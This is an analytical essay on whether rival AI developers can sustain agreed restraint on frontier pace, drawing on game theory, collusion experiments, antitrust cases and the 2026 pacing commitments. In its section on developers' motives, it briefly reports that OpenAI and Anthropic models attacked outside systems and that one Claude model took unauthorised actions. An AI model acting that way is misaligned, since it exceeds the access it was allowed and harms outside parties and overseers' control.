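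An earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) shows how large the difference can be. They set T = 50, P = 25, S = 12 and a 75% chance of another round, then varied R, the reward for mutual cooperation. At R = 32, the 75% chance is just above the ordinary threshold of 0.72, so cooperation is possible, but it is below the stricter threshold of 0.82. A player needs to be 81% confident that the other will cooperate, and people cooperated about a fifth of the time. At R = 48, the confidence needed falls to 16%, and people cooperated about three quarters of the time.

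By this measure, two developers with a discount factor of 0.9 have good prospects and two at 0.69 have poor ones. But conditions in the laboratory were more favorable than those in the AI industry. Participants saw each other's choices perfectly and played many separate games, so they could learn from failed attempts, while developers may get only one.

Talking helps firms collude. In *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, Miguel Fonseca and Hans-Theo Normann (2012) ran experimental markets in which two to eight firms set prices, with and without a chat window. Firms that could talk earned more at every market size, and the gain was largest in medium-sized markets. They also kept colluding after the experimenters switched the chat off.

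In an experiment reported in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (2014), David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn found that credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages for sustaining collusion, though promises to collude also helped. Participants who could send only a limited set of messages did not make credible threats, even though the set allowed for threats. The chance to renegotiate made collusion easier, although in theory it could make collusion harder because firms would agree to forgive every breach. This suggests that a general declaration in favour of safety would do less to sustain restraint among AI developers than a discussion of how they would respond to a breach.

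### What developers would have to settle

Firms can sometimes coordinate on a price without communicating. One raises its price, the others see the increase and match it, and all of them can see if someone undercuts. Safety has no single figure to match. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, cites Anthropic's list of what a credible pause must specify: "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates."

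The developers must first agree on what counts as a breach. Suppose both endorse "adequate testing", but A takes this to mean two weeks of tests and B six. If A releases a model after two weeks, B will think A cut corners, even though A believes it complied. Such disputes work like false alarms. In the earlier example with a 50% chance of detection, restraint survived a 5% false-alarm rate but failed at 20%. A rule vague enough to cause a dispute in one quarter out of five could therefore ruin the arrangement even if both firms are sincere.

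They also need an accepted way to show compliance, since a warning that only one firm has seen is a poor basis for a response. And they must know when the response ends. If A expects two quarters of punishment and B expects three, A returns to restraint while B is still cutting corners. A earns 2 that quarter and may conclude that B has committed a new breach.

Developers could settle some of the terms by publishing their own policies and reading one another's, but this is slow and works badly when a rule depends on facts they won't publish. Discussing the terms directly is the quickest way to settle them, but it also carries the most legal risk under antitrust law, the American name for competition law.

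### When talking becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on collusion, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a violation requires an agreement. If each developer slows down because it expects the others to do the same, and they have agreed on nothing, their conduct is generally lawful. Courts treat such restraint very differently from restraint that rivals agreed on at a meeting, although economists see the same equilibrium in both cases. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs who allege parallel conduct must also allege facts that suggest an agreement.

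Whether an agreement is legal under antitrust law depends largely on how a court classifies it. Courts assess most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing benefits to competition against harms. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without hearing any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause is in form an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

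Felstead discusses several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and the other developers pause work on similar models. For each version, the table gives Felstead's view of the legal risk and what the version contributes to lasting restraint. The table also adds a pause required by law.

| Design | What it contributes | Antitrust risk |
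|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because nobody is committed to anything | Low |
| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | An outsider runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Intermediate |
| The developers sign a pausing agreement | Explicit terms, notice and penalties | High, possibly illegal per se |
| A statute requires the pause | Government enforcement | Largely disappears |

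The features that would make a pause hold, such as commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection, would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. The statute avoids this problem, but only by providing an outside enforcer, which a self-enforcing arrangement is meant to do without.

Developers could argue for the rule of reason. Even in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a leading authority against output limits, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because college sport cannot exist unless the teams agree on some restraints. AI developers would find that argument harder to make, since they can sell models without a joint pause.

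Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards monitored pauses, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside any transaction. A company would still risk years of litigation, triple damages, and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy.

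In the running example, legal risk could undo an arrangement that would otherwise hold. If an agreement costs each firm an average of 1 a quarter in legal expenses and expected damages, R falls to 9. The ordinary threshold then rises from 0.6 to 0.7, and the stricter one from 0.714 to 0.786. If the cost exceeds 3 a quarter, restraint fails even at a discount factor of 0.9.

Developers that avoid a formal agreement still face antitrust risk, because even an offer that no rival accepts can lead to a case. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude. Its chief executive had described the terms on which the company would end a price war during a conference call with stock analysts. Valassis settled. A developer's published promise to hold back if its rivals do is similarly conditional, although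 a promise about safety precautions is much easier to defend than one about prices.

A clause in OpenAI's charter may raise antitrust concerns. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that a promise to stop competing could be unilateral. Assisting the other project presumably requires its consent, so there may then be an agreement to restrict output.

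Many forms of safety cooperation don't limit any developer's output. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, incident reports, pooled computing power and common technical standards alongside pauses. These other measures raise fewer antitrust problems than pauses, though exchanging commercially sensitive information can still be a problem. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models that were already public, and Felstead suggests they may have done so because they feared regulators.

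### *Buist v. Anthropic*

This legal risk became an actual lawsuit on 18 September 2026, when four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs are AI users in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent subscribers to those services nationwide.

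The plaintiffs claim that the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this gives subscribers less for their money. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

The complaint contains no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and on press reports, and they allege that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. Their account runs as follows:

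- In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked for government support for a global effort.
- On 12 September, Amodei published the essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day.
- Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation.
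- The day after that, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) also reported this remark.

The plaintiffs draw one of their main arguments from the essay, in which Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". They respond that no waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption and no agency ordered the companies to slow down. They treat his request as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's decision not to wait as proof of intent.

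The plaintiffs object to companies replacing individual responsibility with collective restraint. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Nor do they allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argued that leaving AI safety to private agreements between powerful companies could itself end in catastrophe. When the Associated Press reported the case on 19 September, the day after the filing, none of the four companies had responded to the agency and no court had considered the claims.

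The plaintiffs have a useful precedent in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema operator sent film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and proposed common terms, and the distributors then adopted substantially those terms. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy, even without proof of a secret meeting, because each distributor had joined knowing that the scheme depended on the others taking part.

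Amodei's essay and the replies look less like an agreement than the film distributors' conduct did. The distributors changed their contracts in specific ways, whereas an executive who endorses an essay has not necessarily accepted any particular limit on pace. The request for a waiver could also be innocent, because a company that had not yet agreed to anything would sensibly ask for permission first. Lehane's remark is more awkward for the companies because it describes actual dealings, though working together on safety tests would be very different from agreeing to train more slowly. The plaintiffs would also have to show that an agreement harmed subscribers.

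Their economic argument is easier to accept. They say the companies agreed that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce", which is close to a definition of restraint on pace. If courts treated public endorsements like these as agreements, developers would have a reason to stop talking about pace and rely on watching one another instead. The market experiments suggest that coordinating without communication works reasonably well for two firms and badly for four or more.

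### The argument over an exemption

Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's decision not to wait for one may be compatible, because the two men may have had different activities in mind. A company can share test methods or admit evaluators without promising to slow down. Altman also welcomed a federal framework for safety requirements.

The requests later seem to have grown. AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration saw this as an attempt by established companies to keep competitors out.

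Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

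Some critics who favour stronger regulation are just as hostile. Hanley and Rao, in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks without an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said in October that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

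The suspicion has a sound basis in the theory, which includes only the firms' own payoffs. Companies that wanted an exemption for selfish reasons would make the same safety arguments as companies that wanted it for good ones. But profiting from an agreement doesn't prove that a company's safety arguments are insincere, because an agreement can be self-enforcing only if its members profit from it.

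Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and favoured official guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought the *Professional Engineers* decision arguably prevented agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and feared that if safety could justify a restraint, other social goals soon would too. A third wanted AI regulated in advance, arguing that developers had already shown that their incentives did not protect the public. The Chamber, a business lobby, did not name the specialists, so their answers are more useful as arguments than as a measure of professional opinion.

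Several existing legal tools fall short of a full exemption. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins believes that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate implies, according to Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Felstead described the main options in March:

- The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives qualifying joint research the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. It excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to amend it to cover pauses. Felstead suggests a time-limited and reviewable exception for pauses tied to specific dangers.
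- The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Congress could copy it for dangerous AI capabilities.
- The Department of Justice and the FTC could replace the guidelines on collaboration that they withdrew in December 2024. They have since opened a public inquiry on the subject.
- Companies could ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which gives its view of a specific proposal.

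Guidance and review letters are quicker than legislation, but a letter covers only what the department intends to do. Consumers like the *Buist* plaintiffs can still sue, so a true waiver needs a statute. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence when they act under a government-sponsored voluntary agreement, and officials used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But Congress wrote that law mainly to increase the supply of essential goods, so it is poorly suited to coordinating a slowdown.

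The case for new legal protection is strongest for joint pauses, which courts may condemn under existing law without considering their purpose. It is much weaker for shared tests and incident reports, and the case for a waiver covering only conversations falls somewhere between. Such a waiver would let developers settle what counts as a breach and how to respond, and Fonseca and Normann's result suggests that a short period of talking might be enough to support restraint long afterwards. But developers could also use these conversations to coordinate on prices, and the same result suggests that this collusion might continue after the meetings stopped. A government observer with a full record of each meeting would reduce that risk.

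### A cartel against cleaner cars

In July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had colluded from 2009 to 2014 to hold back a technology that makes diesel exhaust cleaner. The case did not involve price fixing.

The technology injects a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which harm people's lungs. Cleaning more thoroughly uses more fluid, so a car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. At regular technical meetings, the companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges and shared their estimates of how much fluid a car would use. These agreements and estimates reassured each company that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million in total. It had never before condemned a cartel solely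 for restricting technical development.

The cartel operated under the same conditions that would help AI developers maintain restraint. It had few members, who met often and understood one another's engineering. Each would rather skip an expensive improvement if its rivals skipped it too. A company that broke the agreement could advertise a cleaner car, but the others could remove that advantage by releasing cleaner models of their own.

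The case also shows how illegality changes the payoffs. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. Competition authorities offer such immunity to get members to report one another, and it adds a reward to what a member already gains by defecting. If a safety agreement were illegal, the member most tempted to defect might also be able to report it in exchange for immunity.

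In a decision published in 2000, however, the European Commission approved an agreement in which washing-machine makers with more than 90% of European sales stopped making or importing their least efficient models. The agreement limited consumers' choice and was likely to raise prices, but the Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the machines. EU law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it brings enough technical or economic progress and gives consumers a fair share of the benefits. US courts have less freedom to weigh benefits to society against a restriction of competition.

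The washing-machine makers set a minimum efficiency that any of them could exceed, whereas the carmakers' understanding worked as a maximum. A regulator could use this distinction to judge many AI agreements. A rule that every developer must run classifiers at least as good as a shared standard sets a minimum. An understanding that nobody will exceed the standard sets a maximum, and would suppress the competition on safety that Amodei calls a race to the top. Regulators would need to watch for minimums turning into maximums, since developers can all stop at a common standard even if the rule lets them exceed it.

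A pause is harder to classify because it sets a minimum for caution and a maximum for progress. One test is who would suffer if a single member defected. If one carmaker had defected, drivers would have had cleaner cars and everyone else cleaner air. If one AI developer defects from a pause, its customers get a better model sooner, but other people bear more risk. Judging the pause then depends on how large that risk is, a technical question that an antitrust court is poorly equipped to decide.

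The design of the pause can still provide evidence. A pause that begins when a model fails a published test and ends when developers meet a published condition is easier to justify than an open-ended promise to go slower. If developers only need to know whether a rival has complied, an independent evaluator can tell them, so a regulator should question any direct exchange of product plans or release dates. It should also check whether newcomers can join on equal terms and whether the members still compete on price. Secrecy would be a bad sign, although acting in public did not protect the defendants in *Buist* from a lawsuit.

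## Applying the tests to the AI developers' commitments of late 2026

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI developers each endorsed a slower pace of development. A White House accord, a delayed training run and several proposals for going further followed over the next eleven weeks. To judge whether rivals' expected responses sustain any of this restraint, we first need to separate what the developers promised from what they only proposed or praised.

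### Who promised what

In the essay that started it, Amodei set out three steps. Every frontier developer would give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, because the other two needed the cooperation of the rest of the industry and of governments. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting training.

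Musk replied an hour later with "Dario is right." Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Neither reply promised any action. Altman went further. He agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and said that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He also backed independent auditors and shared standards, but Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that he did not take pacing to mean an end to innovation.

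On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that a company training frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
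- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from all the others

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord adds no regulatory requirements, so a company that ignores it faces no new legal penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility.

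Two steps that Amodei announced on 30 November slow development directly, which none of the four layers does. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei called this wait an experiment and proposed one of 60 to 90 days for legislation.

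OpenAI made its own proposal the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman also think it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

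| Date | Who | What | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic | Employee-like access for evaluators | Commitment |
| 12 September | OpenAI | The same access | Commitment, with details to follow |
| 12 September | Musk and Hassabis | Endorsing Amodei's essay | Statement of support |
| 29 September | Six companies | Four layers of oversight and regular meetings | Voluntary commitment |
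| 30 November | Anthropic | Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | Decision already in effect |
| 30 November | Anthropic | 14-day wait for each new frontier model | Commitment, as an experiment |
| 30 November | Amodei | Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Proposal |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Agreed limits on capability | Proposal |

### How much time the waits would buy

In September Amodei hoped pacing would provide "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. The measures he has since announced or proposed would provide much less time, according to every available estimate.

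In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The total exceeds 14 days because the wait applies to each new model. But during each wait, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

| Restraint | Estimate by | Milestone | Delay |
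|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
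| 60-to-90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

These figures agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because Lifland, Gould and Bostock all used the AI Futures Project's modelling. The figures differ partly because they measure different milestones, and the waits have more time to add up before a later milestone.

Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls these assumptions generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Congress is also unlikely to pass a law by January.

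Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, did a simpler calculation. If it takes six more generations of models before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and no progress happens during the waits, then six waits of 14 days gain 84 days. Häggström describes these assumptions as optimistic. Gould and Bostock reject the assumption that research stops entirely, which largely explains why Häggström's figure is more than twice theirs.

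Even a delay of 126 days is only about a third of a year. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay when the wait is 14 days and 2.1 days when it is 60. If each day of a longer wait added about two days, a one-year delay would require waiting roughly six months for every new model.

If only Anthropic waits, the world may gain less time than Anthropic gives up. Suppose Anthropic would reach a milestone three weeks before OpenAI. However long Anthropic waits, the milestone is delayed by at most three weeks, because OpenAI would reach it by then. The larger estimates therefore matter only if the closest rivals wait too, or if Anthropic is far ahead.

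The pretraining delay looks especially weak by this measure, at two or three days, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. But Anthropic said it wanted better security and alignment in place before training began. If the extra six weeks make the next model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon.

### What the restraint costs

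Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be nearly half of it. Lifland's estimate suggests a much smaller sacrifice, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Both could be right, because a late pretraining run can postpone the next product by weeks, and so lose sales, while barely slowing the research that leads to dangerous capabilities.

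The 14-day wait probably reduces Anthropic's sales even less. It restricts one use of a new model inside the company, so by itself it doesn't stop Anthropic from selling the model. Anthropic may be giving up more in capabilities research. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

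Small sacrifices are easier to sustain, even though they leave the threshold discount factor unchanged. Suppose a short wait puts a tenth as much at stake as the running example, whose figures are illustrative. A firm then gains 0.6 instead of 6 by cutting corners alone and loses 0.4 instead of 4 by restraining alone. Because all the payoffs shrink in proportion, the threshold is still 0.6.

If a firm earns goodwill worth 1 a quarter from staff, customers and officials for showing restraint, then in this smaller game it does better to show restraint whether or not its rival does. In the full-sized game, a firm that cut corners alone would still be 5 better off that quarter, even after forgoing the same goodwill. A developer could therefore keep a 14-day wait for years to protect its reputation, yet abandon a 90-day wait as soon as rivals stopped matching it.

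### Putting the commitments through the tests

| Test | Evidence so far | What is missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Anthropic took small steps alone but wants the long wait in law | What each rival would lose by matching it | Undecided |
| Patience | Even odds of an end in 2027 imply a discount factor of 0.82 | The forecasts that executives act on | Passed for three developers, failed for five |
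| Visibility | Evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has promised similar access | Findings that rivals can use, and a checkable start to each wait | Undecided |
| Response to a breach | Anthropic's November steps are unilateral, and the accord relies on self-policing | A stated response that rivals would believe | Failed |
| Number and outsiders | The accord includes five American developers and no Chinese ones | An arrangement with Chinese developers | Undecided for short waits, failed for a year or more |
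| Decisive lead | Breaking one short wait gains little | How much a lead of four months is worth | Passed for 14 days, undecided for 60 to 90 |
| Reaching restraint | Four developers endorsed pacing in public | Agreed terms and legal room to negotiate them | Undecided |

In the running example, no profit-seeking firm would restrain itself alone, but Anthropic took both November steps without a promise from any rival. Either the steps cost too little to create a dilemma, or Anthropic cares about more than profit. The 60-to-90-day wait looks more like a dilemma, because Häggström observes that Amodei wants it but won't adopt it without guarantees that competitors will too.

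The other developers have revealed less about their payoffs, because they gave up almost nothing by endorsing an essay. The money at stake also gives them reason to hurry. The day after the companies signed the accord, Basu reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic described a path to more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology might pose existential risks.

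Patience is less of an obstacle. At a discount factor of 0.82, the example's thresholds allow three developers to sustain restraint but not five. If the contest is 75% likely to end in 2027, they allow only two. Altman may have made OpenAI somewhat more patient by deciding not to take it public in 2026. He said OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But OpenAI needs $30 billion, so it still has to satisfy investors.

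The 14-day wait hardly affects the developers' patience. Suppose the contest has an even chance of ending by the end of 2027. If the wait pushed that date back by two weeks, the chance of the contest ending in any given quarter would fall only from 15.9% to about 15.4%.

Some promises are more visible to rivals than others. METR's staff can examine Anthropic from the inside, and rivals can read what METR publishes. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. Their reports may help the company correct its mistakes, but competitors can't respond to reports they never see.

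Even evaluators inside the company would find the 14-day wait hard to check, because they would have to decide when training ended, whether the model advanced the frontier, and whether each use of it counted as capabilities research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a rule that requires less judgement. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, for each saved version of a model. Staff could then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed.

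This rule replaces a vague starting point with a recorded date. It also covers nearly every internal use, so an auditor wouldn't need to know why a researcher was running the model. Someone would still have to decide which models are capable enough for the rule to apply, and annawang suggests a penalty for developers that wrongly claim an exemption.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pretraining delay was a real concession, or whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Evaluators could confirm that no run began before January, but they would also need to see Anthropic's earlier schedule to know whether it gave anything up. A third commenter thought an employee would expose a fake delay, which is plausible if many people knew the original plan.

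The commitments clearly fail the test of response to a breach. The accord gives a signatory no reason to expect that cutting corners would end anyone else's restraint. If one company weakened its controls, the others could complain at their next meeting, but they have not said they would do anything else. Anthropic's 14-day wait is only an experiment, so Anthropic could drop it if OpenAI raced ahead. But a threat to do so would be weak, because OpenAI would lose little if Anthropic's research sped up by a few weeks.

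Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still contains the closest thing to a trigger strategy, a promise to match competitors' precautions if all of them are careful. Amodei presented the November steps as unilateral, so a rival can't expect to preserve them by behaving well. The US government has shown that it can hold back a developer's models, but that would be enforcement from outside, not by rival developers. According to Fortune, export controls, not a broken promise to other developers, caused Anthropic's suspension in the summer.

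Outsiders limit how long any American slowdown can last. Amodei says American models rarely lead Chinese ones by more than 6 to 12 months, and he wrote in September that a slowdown longer than the lead would let Chinese projects pull ahead. The extra "year or two" he hoped for would therefore equal or exceed that lead. A delay of 126 days would fit within a six-month lead but not a three-month one.

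A slowdown of a year or more would need China's cooperation, and there is little sign of that. Days after the accord, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported Trump's refusal, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. Amodei welcomed a smaller step by the two governments towards a hotline for reporting incidents. Lifland argues that American developers should pause first, to show China that they are serious, and then negotiate. In the running example, they would accept a payoff of 2 for a while in the hope of reaching 10.

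It is harder to say which American developer is most tempted to abandon restraint. Musk's endorsement was surprising because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, but it was only three words long and gives little evidence of what his company would give up. Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord for Meta but was not among the leaders who endorsed pacing on 12 September.

A single breach of a waiting period would probably not decide the contest. A developer that skipped one 14-day wait would get two weeks of research with a slightly better model than it would otherwise have used. Because that gain is small, the wait does little to slow developers down and gives them little reason to skip it.

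Repeated breaches of a longer wait would matter more. Gould and Bostock estimate that a developer that secretly skipped every 60-day wait could reach superintelligence about four months before an otherwise equal rival that kept the rule. That lead is as large as the usual gap between American developers. In the running example, with a prize of 1,000 and a discount factor of 0.82, a developer would benefit from a breach that raised its chance of winning by as little as 1.2 percentage points. Checks would have to be frequent enough to catch the developer before the gains built up.

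The statements of 12 September may have made restraint easier to reach, because each leader now knows that the others have publicly accepted the idea. The terms are still unsettled. The public exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic over perplexity is useful, but the antitrust suit over the September statements gives both companies a reason to keep such exchanges vague.

### Why else developers might hold back

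Since no credible response to a breach supports the commitments, something else must explain the restraint that already exists.

Conviction explains part of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training over the summer, before any of the pledges, because their own models had attacked outside systems. Neither needed a threat from a rival to do so. Nolan reported that one of the Anthropic incidents involved Claude Mythos 5 taking unauthorised actions. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. But conviction has had its limits, since in February Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and at other times acts because circumstances force it to.

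The developers may have announced their restraint so prominently for the sake of their reputations. OpenAI had a particular need to appear trustworthy. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anthropic also had reason to appear trustworthy, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The promises may still have been sincere.

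The developers may also have hoped to influence regulation. The September statements came 52 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. This motive fits the accord well, because the accord let the companies promise oversight without accepting new legal duties. It fits less well with Amodei's November essay, since he wants federal rules to serve as a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies that follow them to remain liable for harm.

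Sacks gave a more hostile explanation. On the night of 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote that failing to do so would show they were seeking "regulatory capture". Established companies could benefit if audits and risk assessments were too expensive for newcomers. But Anthropic has since accepted part of the dare, and its 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it would not bind a newcomer that was still catching up.

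These motives can operate together, and the same promise is consistent with all of them. But each would lead a developer to act differently next.

| Explanation | If a rival openly broke its promise | Other conduct to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction | The developer keeps its safeguards, though it might speed up to avoid falling behind | Costly restraint that nobody outside can see |
| Reputation | It keeps restraining while staff and customers reward the contrast | Effort concentrated on practices that are easy to publicise |
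| Expected regulation | It keeps restraining while Congress seems likely to act | Restraint that fades after a bill fails or an election passes |
| Advantage to incumbents | It calls for legal rules that bind everyone | Support for fixed costs, and opposition to limits that bind only leaders |
| Rivals' expected responses | It stops restraining, and resumes once the punishment is over | Spending on monitoring rivals, and clear warnings about what a breach would bring |

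Conviction and a trigger strategy are the hardest to tell apart, because a developer that cares only about safety might also restrain itself only when its rivals do. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives an example. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it leads the race and a 60% chance if a rival does. Anthropic would then believe that stopping alone increases the danger, so it would ask everyone to slow down but keep going if they refused.

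What a developer relaxed would show whether it was punishing a rival or protecting its own lead. If OpenAI broke an agreement on pace, a safety-minded Anthropic might protect its lead by ending its 14-day wait. It would have no reason to remove its classifiers against biological weapons, since that would add danger without making its next model much better. A developer that wanted to punish OpenAI would choose the response that hurt OpenAI most and announce it beforehand.

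OpenAI's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is weak evidence of reciprocity. It came within hours, as one would expect if each developer was willing to restrain itself once another did. But OpenAI would also have looked bad if it had refused. OpenAI would give stronger evidence by adopting the 14-day wait, which fewer people would notice, and making it conditional on Anthropic keeping its own.

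Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January, which will give us another chance to compare the explanations. If it starts as soon as its security and alignment work is ready, regardless of what OpenAI and Google do, the delay was probably unilateral. If it waits longer because a rival has verifiably paused, or starts early because one has sped up, its rivals are influencing its decision. Even then, we would need to know whether the rival had expected that reaction and taken it into account.
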